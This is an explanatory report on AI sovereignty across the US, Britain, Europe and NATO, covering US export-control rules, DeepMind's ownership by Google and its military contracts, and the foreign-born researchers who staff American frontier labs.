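# Frontier AI in the United States, Britain, Europe and NATO: where labs sit, who works in them and which allies may use their models

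## Where frontier AI is built and what gives a government control over it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The frontier models of late 2026 write software, analyse long documents, work through research problems and find security flaws in widely used programs. Few companies can train one, and nearly all of the leading ones (the "frontier labs") are American or Chinese. A hospital in Manchester or a NATO command that uses such a model therefore usually rents it from a company abroad, which must obey its own government.

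In June 2026 a US order barred foreign nationals from two models made by Anthropic, a lab in San Francisco, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, collected the European reactions, including one from Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, who compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Philippe and others want what is usually called AI sovereignty, a country's ability to build, run and govern the AI it depends on without another state's permission.

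### What it takes to build a frontier model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. A lab sets them by feeding text, code and images through a network built from those numbers and adjusting them slightly whenever the network predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips working together, and is followed by further training on practical tasks. A person could copy the finished weights onto a few disks, but running them for millions of users takes whole data centres.

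The chips and data centres, together called compute, are very unevenly spread. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI, reported by Nolan. Money is also a constraint. The University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a policy brief on Britain's options, put the British government's AI investment at £2 billion. Microsoft alone had announced £22 billion for infrastructure in Britain, and it will own the chips this money buys, so an American company will own chips located in Britain.

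A lab also needs people who have trained large models before. Much of the skill is practical, such as choosing which data to mix in, noticing when a month-long run is going wrong and deciding whether to restart it. Researchers can practise this only where somebody pays for the compute, so experience builds up where the chips and money already are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the United States still has more AI talent than any other country, though the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the latest year alone.

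### The leading developers

The table lists eight developers with the score of each one's best model at the end of October 2026.

| Developer | Country of ownership | Seat of leadership | Main research sites | Best score (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | United States | Mountain View; its AI unit, Google DeepMind, in London | London, Mountain View | 59.4 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Anthropic | United States | San Francisco | San Francisco, London, Zurich | 58.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
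| OpenAI | United States | San Francisco | San Francisco, London | 56.9 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Meta | United States | Menlo Park | Menlo Park, New York, Paris | 49.7 (Muse Wonder Full) |
| Moonshot AI | China | Beijing | Beijing | 46.0 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | United States | California and Texas | San Francisco Bay Area | 35.0 (Grok 4.7) |
| DeepSeek | China | Hangzhou | Hangzhou, Beijing | 32.5 (V4.1 Flash) |
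| Mistral | France | Paris | Paris | 26.0 (Large 4) |

The scores come from LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which copies them from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. They match the results Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 27 October for the models then available. The index combines nine tests and gives equal weight to office-type knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis describes it as primarily a test of English text, so being unusually good in French or Polish does little to raise a model's score.

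The order of the top three doesn't mean much. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-6.2, and the blogger thezvi reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the top models tied at 62 when Fable ran one setting below its maximum.

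The distance between the leaders and Europe's best entry is more telling. Mistral has fewer than half of Google's points, and the machine-learning writer Raschka, who breaks the total down by category, calculated 40.6 for Large 4 in knowledge work but only 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. Coding is the ability that matters most for finding and repairing security flaws, so on this evidence a European ministry could give up American models for drafting and summarising at a much lower cost than for cyber defence. (Raschka also warns against comparing scores across versions of the index, since the tests themselves change. All the figures above come from version 5.)

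### Four sources of control

Giving each lab a nationality is harder than the table makes it look. A table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google DeepMind under both the United Kingdom and the United States, while another Epoch AI table lists it under the United States only. Either choice is defensible, because four things tie a lab to a government and they can be in different countries.

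Ownership is the most familiar source of government control. The owner decides which models the lab builds, who may buy them and where the profit goes, and its home government can pressure the owner on all of those decisions.

A government has a different set of powers when a lab's leaders and staff work in its country. It issues the visas, taxes the salaries and can send inspectors to the office. It also benefits less formally, because people who learned to train models in London, for example, may later start companies there.

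The government of the country where AI computing hardware is located can cut the hardware's power or order its operator to shut it down, even if the owner is foreign and every user lives elsewhere.

A government can also control a lab through the law that binds it, which can apply well beyond the country's borders. American export rules, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, cover every item in the United States and every item of American origin anywhere in the world. They also cover many foreign-made products that contain controlled American parts or software, generally once these exceed 25% of the product's value, or 10% for a short list of countries under the tightest restrictions. For some items there is no minimum. The Bureau notes that an item can fall under the rules without needing a licence. For most trade with allies, then, Washington holds this power in reserve.

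Washington can stop nearly all the work of a French citizen who trains models in London for an American company, using chips in Texas. It can order her employer to close her account or the data centre to halt her training run, and it can require a licence before the company sends her controlled technology. If a British colleague in London shows her controlled source code, American rules treat this as a re-export to France because she is French, according to Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* explains that a release to a foreign national needs a licence only if shipping the same item to that person's home country would need one. Under the ordinary rules, her nationality may therefore make no difference unless Washington decides to control exports to France.

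The British government can end her right to work in Britain, regulate the London office and use British export law to restrict what the company sends abroad from there. The French government has no authority over the office where she works or the chips she uses, but it can help keep the finished model off the European market through EU law or try to draw her home with a better job.

These are all ways to stop her work. If the US government cuts her off, neither the British nor the French government can switch the Texas machines back on or make the company restore her login. Only the United States and the company can keep the work going, though several governments can interrupt it, and most of the allied complaints since June stem from this.

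### Export controls, and why remote use fits them badly

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before providing a technology to certain countries or people. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on commercial technology, and the State Department runs those on arms.

American export law also covers "deemed exports", which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* defines as releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States. A demonstration, a site visit or a spoken briefing can count as a release, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. The law treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so showing controlled infrared-camera technology to a Chinese engineer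 in New Mexico counts as sending it to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* exclude green-card holders (permanent residents), people who have become American citizens, refugees and people with asylum from the category of "foreign person". All other foreigners count, from tourists to diplomats. "Foreign national" is a broader term, though many people use the two as synonyms. An Indian engineer with a green card is still a national of India but is not a foreign person under these rules. The difference matters to a lab with many immigrants on its staff, and the June order, as Anthropic described it, concerned foreign *nationals*.

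If the French researcher moves from London to her employer's California office on a work visa, showing her controlled source code becomes a deemed export to France. New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains that her employer must already have certified in the visa petition whether it needs a licence for this. If she got a green card, the rule would no longer apply to her. BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship, according to a second set of answers also titled Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. If she had become a British citizen before moving, it would therefore count releases to her as releases to Britain, even if she kept her French passport. The arms rules are stricter and, as Boston College notes, take account of every citizenship a person has ever held.

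BIS added its current definitions of "export", "release" and "foreign person" in a Federal Register rule (2016), years before anyone sold access to a frontier model. These definitions work reasonably well for a machine, a blueprint or a program on a disk, because an official can look up the item on a control list, check the destination and decide.

When someone in Lyon sends a question to a model in Texas, the weights stay in Texas and the user never sees the source code. The deemed-export rule, in Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, covers technology and source code "(but not object code)". Object code is the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, and a remote user does not receive even that. The user receives only an answer, which might be a recipe or a working cyberattack, and no official can classify it in advance because it does not exist until the user asks. A government that wants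 to control such use has two unattractive options. It can treat access itself as the export, which would also restrict harmless questions, or it can try to police the answers one at a time.

When access counts as the export, somebody also has to establish who the user is, which is difficult because an account name does not reveal a nationality. Many users never log in to the model. Their employer's sales software or coding tool calls it through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, and sometimes an automated agent makes the call with no person present. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reviewed these cases for its clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* and concluded that a company may have to trace every internal tool that could pass a request to a restricted model. Americans also lost access to the two models in June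 because Anthropic did not try to sort its customers by nationality.

The rules do not cover published software and information, except for some encryption code, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. If model weights count as software or information, which seems the natural reading, a developer can take a model outside these rules by publishing its weights for anyone to download.

### Kinds of access

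"Access" to a frontier model can mean four things, and a government that has secured one of them may have none of the others.

Most customers use a model that runs on the developer's machines. They get its full ability without owning a chip, but the developer can change or withdraw the service at any moment. According to the University of Cambridge brief, AI suppliers can disrupt a service remotely and instantly, unlike suppliers in physical manufacturing. Developers also restrict some models to approved customers. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Cyber, which had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS. Approved foreign governments or organisations that may use American models closed to others have a form of trusted-partner access.

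Testing a model before release is a narrower privilege. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Its staff can learn about new models before the public does, which helps the government prepare its defences. But a testing agreement does not by itself entitle British hospitals to use the model afterwards, and it does not let the institute block the release. Britain's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, which cover security research among other subjects, are non-binding.

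A government that holds the weights is in a much stronger position, since it can run the model on its own computers. If the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published the weights, the government does not need the developer's consent. But the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. Artificial Analysis put the gap at 12 points in late October, up from 3 under the previous version of its index, and it counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. Chinese models led among those whose weights anybody could download, which is a problem for a NATO member looking for an alternative to American supply. Stored weights also go out of date, and a country without enough chips cannot run them for many people at once.

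Taking part in development means helping a lab choose the data, run the training and decide what the model should refuse to do. It is the only one of the four that teaches a country how to build the next model. The University of Cambridge brief criticises Britain's partnerships with large technology companies as mostly agreements about access, and proposes joint development programmes and knowledge-transfer requirements instead. Employment in a lab also transfers some knowledge informally. If the French researcher leaves London for a company in Paris, she takes her experience of training large models with her, although her contract and, for controlled technology, American licensing rules still limit what she may pass on.

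## DeepMind: a London laboratory owned by an American company

Google DeepMind develops Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and the AI features of its search engine. The lab began as a British start-up and still does much of its research in London, but Google has owned it since 2014, and the executive who runs it day to day now works in California. Britain can make laws that apply to the lab's offices and the many researchers it has there, but Google, an American company, decides what the lab builds and who may use it.

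### From start-up to subsidiary

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy who had designed video games and then studied the brain, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes him as saying that he chose London mainly for its talent, which American companies were overlooking, and that he expected no competition for four or five years. The company made its name in deep reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly attempts a task, such as a video game, and adjusts itself to raise its score.

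Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about £400 million. Hassabis had turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, according to Fortune (2026), and the sale alarmed Elon Musk so much that he helped start OpenAI as a rival.

British politicians hardly noticed the sale of DeepMind. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, found no formal government statement about it and only one mention of DeepMind in that year's parliamentary record, in a House of Lords debate on research spending some months later. No British regulator reviewed the purchase.

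### The founders' terms and the merger with Google Brain

The founders asked Google to keep DeepMind's technology out of military and intelligence work and to set up an ethics board, and Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy in 2015 that Google had agreed. Google never named the board's members. The agreement is private, so outsiders have only the founders' description of its terms.

For several years Google ran DeepMind as a separate unit. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years seeking more secure independence through a legal structure like those non-profit groups use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended those talks. DeepMind kept only as much independence as Google's managers chose to give it, and they could take it back without asking anyone in Britain.

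OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In April 2023, Google merged its two large AI research groups, DeepMind in London and Google Brain in California, and Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit. In a message titled *Google DeepMind*, he and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told staff that the unit would bring the researchers together with Google's computing resources and that its work would help power Google's products.

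It's hard to say which side took over the other when Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain* raised the possibility that DeepMind was finished as an independent unit operating from Britain. Yet Hassabis, a Londoner, now ran the American group as well as his own, with far more compute than before. ThePrint's *London’s DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg column, describes DeepMind as an American takeover from the outside and a British one from the inside. Hassabis's authority over the American researchers came from his position, though, which Google could change.

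### The partnership with the British government

In December 2025 DeepMind and the British government announced a partnership based on the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Hassabis and Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, signed the memorandum for a 36-month term, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind, UK govt sign agreement on AI opportunities and security* (2025).

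British scientists get priority access to some of DeepMind's research tools. The lab was also to open an automated laboratory in Britain in 2026, where human researchers would work with AI tools (Claridge, 2025, *UK Government partners with Google on AI deal*). The government might also adopt a version of Gemini for civil servants (Computer Weekly, *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to deliver AI*). A separate memorandum with UK AISI covers safety and security research, and Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, present this as an expansion of earlier work.

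All this is useful to a chemist in Leeds who wants to try a new model early, but it gives the government very little to hold Google to. DSIT (2025) described the memorandum as voluntary and not legally binding, with no financial commitments and no effect on later purchasing decisions. If Google closed the laboratory or withdrew the tools, Britain could complain but would have no legal claim. Hassabis stopped running the lab within eight months of the signing.

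### What became of the promise on military use

In 2014 "DeepMind's technology" meant the work of one small research company. Since the merger it has included Gemini, which Google sells through its cloud business to all kinds of customers, including governments. A promise to keep DeepMind's work away from armies would now stop Google from selling armies its main AI product, and Google has not acted as if it were bound by such a promise. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, Time magazine reported that August.

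In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, Google also made a broader public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that pledge in February 2025. Hassabis, who had described the 2014 condition to Levy, defended the new policy in a blog post he co-wrote, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

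*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon run Gemini on its classified networks for any lawful purpose. Over 580 employees, some of them senior researchers at DeepMind, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The contract contained restrictions, but Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, publicly dismissed them as "meaningless weasel words".

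American law determines what counts as "lawful", and few people at Google, and presumably fewer in London, could see whether the Pentagon was keeping to that limit on a classified network. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June, citing the contract. He had argued against it inside the company for months and had tried to persuade Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist.

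OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed deals similar to Google's. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Nolan writes that the Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. An American lab that insists on such limits may therefore lose a lot of business.

Google has never announced that it cancelled the 2014 condition. The founders may have waived it, or it may have covered only the original company's work. The agreement was private and the British government was not a party to it, so nobody outside Google and DeepMind could enforce it.

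### The change of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet. Google did not appoint a new chief executive of the lab. Instead, Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer and a DeepMind researcher for 13 years, became a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. He took charge of Gemini's development, frontier research and the teams behind the Gemini app, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a pair of messages from Pichai and Hassabis published that day. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he had moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View within the past year.

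Google presented the change as Hassabis's own choice. He wrote in his message that he had decided to hand over daily operations because he believes artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities) is close, and he wants time for the larger questions it raises. He also wanted to do more at Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug-discovery company he runs. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* that two people familiar with his thinking also said that nobody had pushed him out and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive.

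Many of the staff saw authority moving to Mountain View. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to headquarters and that the lab was losing some of its independence, though one called this only a "small step" in a longer trend. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, gives a business reason for the shift. After the 2023 merger, the researchers still worked on two continents, which slowed decisions and frustrated people in both places. Google's most powerful model was months late and behind its rivals in coding. Sebastian Borgeaud, who led an important coding project, had also moved from Britain to California.

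A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting. The company said Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

The two explanations may both be true, since one concerns why Hassabis left the job and the other concerns where the lab is managed day to day. The evidence for his reasons is his own message and the accounts of two unnamed people who know him. The location of daily management is easier to check. The person who oversees Gemini works in Mountain View and reports to the chief executive of Google, which would be true whether Hassabis chose to leave or was forced out. The chair remains in London and advises on models and research but, by his own account, no longer runs operations.

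Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the announcement meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day. Hassabis's message supports him on this point, since it describes Kavukcuoglu and the other leads as having been in charge of Gemini for a while. If so, control of Google's main model moved away from London gradually, without a public decision that a British minister could have objected to.

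Google's results improved afterwards. It released four new Gemini models in the autumn, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score in Artificial Analysis's index at the end of October. This doesn't show that moving the leadership helped, because Hassabis was already praising Gemini 4 in his August message. In a 30 November interview, summarised in Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, Kavukcuoglu attributed the gains to AI systems that help develop their successors. He also mentioned Google's research spending, computing infrastructure and chips as advantages.

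### What Britain gained

Britain's most obvious gain is jobs. Hassabis speaks of a big London base and thousands of researchers, whose salaries Britain taxes. By Ahmed's account, Hassabis also thinks DeepMind showed American technology companies and investors that advanced research could succeed outside Silicon Valley, which persuaded many to put their European head offices in Britain.

DeepMind also accounts for most of Britain's standing in AI research. The AI Now Institute cites a 2023 count of the 100 leading recent AI papers, in which Britain's share of citations was 7.2% with DeepMind and 1.9% without it. (The count says nothing about what DeepMind's researchers would have published at other British institutions had the company never existed.)

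DeepMind staff have also left for new companies. David Silver, one of the lab's best-known researchers, left in 2026 to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, and Simon Bouton, a DeepMind executive for 13 years, was planning to join CuspAI, a London start-up, according to The Straits Times.

But DeepMind's alumni don't always stay in Britain or work for British owners. Arthur Mensch left to co-found Mistral, now France's leading lab. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel prize with Hassabis for predicting protein shapes, joined Anthropic in 2026 with two colleagues from the same project. Some critics add that DeepMind took people and attention that British rivals needed.

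### What it did not gain, and the 1% calculation

The profits from Gemini go to Alphabet. DeepMind's British company has earned its income mainly by doing research for other parts of Alphabet, so Britain can tax what Google pays for that research but not most of what Google later earns from it. Beyond the laws that apply to any company operating there, Britain has no say over when Google releases a model, which countries may use it or what the Pentagon does with it.

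ThePrint's column tries to estimate the loss. Alphabet was worth about $400 billion when it bought DeepMind and has since added roughly $4 trillion. If DeepMind accounted for 1% of Alphabet's current value, it would be worth about $44 billion, or £33 billion at the column's exchange rate. That is about eighty times what Google paid, and would place DeepMind in the top quarter of the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange.

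The columnist says it is hard to know how much of Alphabet's growth DeepMind produced, and assumed 1% to show how much even a small share would be worth. At 0.1% the lab would be worth $4.4 billion, and at 5%, $220 billion. One could argue for a high figure because Hassabis calls DeepMind the engine room of Google's AI and the Gemini app has more than 950 million monthly users, or for a low one because Google had search, YouTube and its advertising business before it owned DeepMind.

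Even a correct percentage would not measure Britain's loss. It would give DeepMind's value inside Google, where it has Google's chips, money and customers. An independent DeepMind would have had to find these itself. The percentage would also leave out what Google spent on the lab after buying it. Shareholders of a London-listed company can live anywhere, so a DeepMind worth £33 billion would not have meant £33 billion for British people.

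### Could DeepMind have grown without Google?

DeepMind cited access to compute as a reason for selling. The AI Now Institute argues that years of low public investment left British companies dependent on private suppliers and under pressure to sell, and that Britain lacked the financial institutions to back them. In 2023 Britain had 1.4% of the world's computing capacity.

DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019 alone, more than Google had paid for the company, and its accounts for that year also record that an Alphabet company forgave loans of about £1.1 billion. An independent DeepMind, with few products to sell, would have needed investors willing to cover such losses for years. Some of its best-known work, including its first successes in predicting protein structures, comes from that period. Costs have risen enormously since. Alphabet planned to spend up to $205 billion in 2026 on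 data centres and other infrastructure, far more than anything the British government has offered.

OpenAI and Anthropic, however, became frontier labs without selling themselves outright, and Mistral has stayed French. But all three were founded after the 2014 sale. OpenAI began partly as a response to it and later relied on Microsoft's money and data centres, while Anthropic and Mistral raised most of their money when investors could already see what large models do. A lab whose programs played video games would have found it much harder to raise such sums in 2014. The other offer Hassabis is known to have had at the time came from Facebook, so refusing Google might have given DeepMind a different American owner.

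DeepMind could conceivably have stayed British as a smaller company that specialised in science, sold shares to several investors and rented compute from Google instead of belonging to it. It is doubtful that such a company would be training frontier models today, given what it cost Google to get there. The column's remedy, a stronger home market for investment, might help the next such company but would take years to build.

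### Non-competes and the reach of local law

DeepMind's London office is subject to English employment law despite its American ownership. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had used non-compete clauses to bar some of its British staff from joining a rival for up to a year after leaving, while paying them in the meantime. English courts enforce such a clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. California refuses to enforce nearly all of them, and since 2024 its law has treated them as void even when signed elsewhere.

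Two people may do the same work on Gemini, one in London under such a contract and the other in Mountain View. If Anthropic offers them both jobs, the Californian can start within weeks, while the Londoner may have to wait a year, during which the methods she knows go out of date. During that year, she also can't join a British start-up that competes with Google. If she moves to San Francisco, Californian law may help her escape the clause, although an English court could still side with DeepMind. British law therefore helps DeepMind's American owner keep staff in London, but it may also give the most impatient of them a reason to emigrate.

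The British government can restrict non-competes without Google's agreement. In November 2025 it published options for limiting or banning them. A ban would let DeepMind's researchers take their experience to British companies sooner, but also to Anthropic's London office, and Google might respond by hiring for its most sensitive work elsewhere.

British labour law also gives the staff some power. In May 2026 a group of London employees, angered by the Pentagon contract, asked Google to recognise a union, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt of its kind at a frontier lab. Google declined to do so voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides then disagreed about which employees the union would represent. If talks fail, a union can apply to a public body, the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order an employer to recognise it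 if enough of the workers are in favour. But such an order obliges the employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so it would not give the staff a vote on military customers.

### Could today's takeover law have stopped the sale?

In 2014 ministers had almost no means of intervening. Under the merger rules of the time, a deal generally qualified for review if the target had more than £70 million of British turnover, or if the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some market. DeepMind had hardly any revenue and sold no product to the public, so the deal almost certainly met neither test.

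The National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, has no turnover threshold. A buyer that wants more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI, must notify the government and wait for approval. The rules define the AI field fairly narrowly, as work on identifying or tracking objects, people or events, on advanced robotics, or on cyber security, so the buyer of a lab that taught programs to play games might not have had to notify. But ministers can call in deals outside the compulsory categories for review, and then block them or attach conditions.

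The Act would have let a minister stop the DeepMind sale, but only if the minister found a risk to national security and judged a ban necessary and proportionate. A minister cannot block a sale just because Britain would lose profits, senior jobs or a promising company. A ban would have been hard to justify in 2014, because the buyer came from Britain's closest ally and the target was famous for video games. The best-known refusals under the Act concern Chinese buyers. In 2022, for example, ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing.

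Conditions on the sale would have been more realistic than a ban. If there was a security reason, a minister could have required Google to keep certain research in Britain or to give the government some access to it. Such promises have a mixed record. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, pledged to increase the number of jobs in Cambridge when it bought the chip designer Arm in 2016, but according to ThePrint's column, such undertakings usually expire or leave room for evasion. A ban, however, could not have stopped DeepMind's researchers from resigning and taking jobs at Google.

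The Act came too late to cover DeepMind's sale to Google, because it applies only to deals completed since November 2020. The change of August 2026 involved no sale of shares for ministers to review. Ian Hogarth, an investor who later chaired UK AISI, asked in 2018 whether Britain should have blocked the sale and whether it could still buy DeepMind out of Google. A purchase would now need either Google's consent or a new law. At the column's illustrative 1%, the price would be about sixteen times the £2 billion that the government had set aside for AI. The buyer would also have to replace Google's chips and persuade the researchers to stay.

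## Foreign-born researchers in American laboratories

Many researchers at American frontier labs grew up in another country. The labs have gained a great deal from this, but officials fear that an employee could take a model's weights, or the methods behind it, to China. The effect of any rule on foreign staff would depend on how many there are, but labs do not publish that number, as *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 article on the American legal website Just Security, notes. Outsiders have instead had to count the people who wrote published papers and work out where they came from.

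### Who counts as foreign

About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to a much-quoted estimate in *Voices of Innovation*, published in 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Sara Abdulla and Husanjot Chahal listed the 100 US-based researchers with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index (an h-index of 30 means 30 papers with at least 30 citations each). The lists overlapped and contained 217 people in all. They then checked CVs, LinkedIn profiles and other public sources, and found that at least 152 of the researchers were born, went to high school or earned a degree abroad.

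Under this definition, the count includes an American who spent a year in Oxford on a master's degree and someone who came from India as a baby and has been a US citizen for forty years. Abdulla and Chahal left out anyone whose background was unclear, which lowers the figure, and they made no claims about immigration status. The sample also differs greatly from the staff of a lab. About 74% of these researchers worked mainly at universities while publishing, and by September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, most were late in their careers or had retired. The most common place of origin was China, with 50 researchers, followed by India, with 14.

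*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, counts researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. It defines a researcher's country of origin as the country of their first degree, so a Chinese student who goes to Berkeley as an undergraduate counts as American. By this measure, 29% of the researchers came from China in 2019 and 47% in 2022.

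MacroPolo has since closed, but The Economist applied its method to 600 randomly chosen papers from the December 2025 NeurIPS conference, with almost 4,000 authors. Half of the authors had started out in China and 12% in the United States. About 35% of authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, and roughly as many had one from the United States. The Economist warns that NeurIPS may not be representative, because Chinese scientists often need conference papers for promotion and many of the best people in America work at labs that publish little.

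### The 38% figure

Just Security also cites MacroPolo, but for numbers that MacroPolo probably never produced. It reports that 38% of researchers at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences took their first degree in China, and that 72% of China-educated researchers now work in the United States. MacroPolo analysed only the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The numbers match *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labelled "version 3.0", on a website called MacroPolo Archive. The site's home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, gives 47% where the tracker gives 38%.

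The archive's other figures are also doubtful. Its tracker puts the share of China-educated researchers who work in China at 11%, down from 16% in 2019. But *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that the original data, which Matt Sheehan helped compile, put the 2019 share at 37%. The Economist found that by 2025 about 68% of authors with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China.

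MacroPolo's 38% figure is for a different group. *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*, in the Asia Business Daily, gives it as the share of top researchers working in the United States who are of Chinese origin, just ahead of the 37% of American origin. *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* (Ngo, 2025) also reports a share of nearly 40% from the 2022 conference data, up from 27% in 2019. Somewhat more than a third of conference-level researchers at American institutions therefore seem to have a Chinese first degree, and the 72% figure is best ignored.

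### What is known about the labs themselves

The Economist also looked up 483 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The list included marketing, design and leadership staff, so the share among researchers may well be higher.

When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining it. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to a memo seen by The New York Times (2025). But such sought-after recruits are weak evidence of where the rest of Meta's staff were born. IFP's *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) found that 25 of the 42 American companies on Forbes magazine's list of promising AI start-ups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had at least one immigrant founder.

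None of this shows how many people a rule on foreign persons would affect. Elon Musk, one of the OpenAI founders in IFP's count, was born in South Africa but is an American citizen. In principle, two-thirds of a lab's staff could be foreign-born and only a fifth of them foreign persons. The labs must have a fair idea of the true numbers, because American employers have to check every new employee's right to work.

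### Theft and pressure

A model may cost billions of dollars to develop, and an employee who copied its weights could save a rival most of that expense. Methods are even easier to take to a rival, since a researcher remembers which expensive experiments failed.

The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked as a software engineer at Google. Federal prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with copying more than 500 confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. They would have helped anyone trying to build similar data centres, but they did not contain a model's weights.

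Officials also worry that China could coerce researchers who have no wish to steal anything. In January 2026 eleven senators asked the energy secretary to ban Chinese citizens from America's 17 national laboratories, which do nuclear and other sensitive research. About 3,200 Chinese citizens, not counting permanent residents, had received clearance to work there in the 2024 fiscal year, according to ANI's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs over AI security risk*. The senators argued that vetting cannot be enough because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services and Beijing intimidates people overseas. An engineer could pass every check honestly and still give in years later if someone put pressure on her parents in China.

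This is a serious objection to vetting, because a background check cannot predict blackmail. But the evidence is general. ANI's report says Freedom House, an American research group, ranks China among the most aggressive governments in pursuing people abroad. The report describes no case of Beijing forcing an AI researcher to hand over a model.

The United States has also often suspected the wrong people. Sheehan and Zhuang write that many of the high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers collapsed on further investigation. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* argues that such policies alienate the scientists whose willingness to come is one of America's main advantages over China.

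The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) calls the contest for researchers largely zero-sum, since each Chinese-born researcher who works in America is one fewer for China. If so, excluding them would weaken American labs and strengthen Chinese ones. But this argument holds only if most of them stay, because someone who spends three years at OpenAI and then joins a Chinese company probably helps that company more than if she had never left China.

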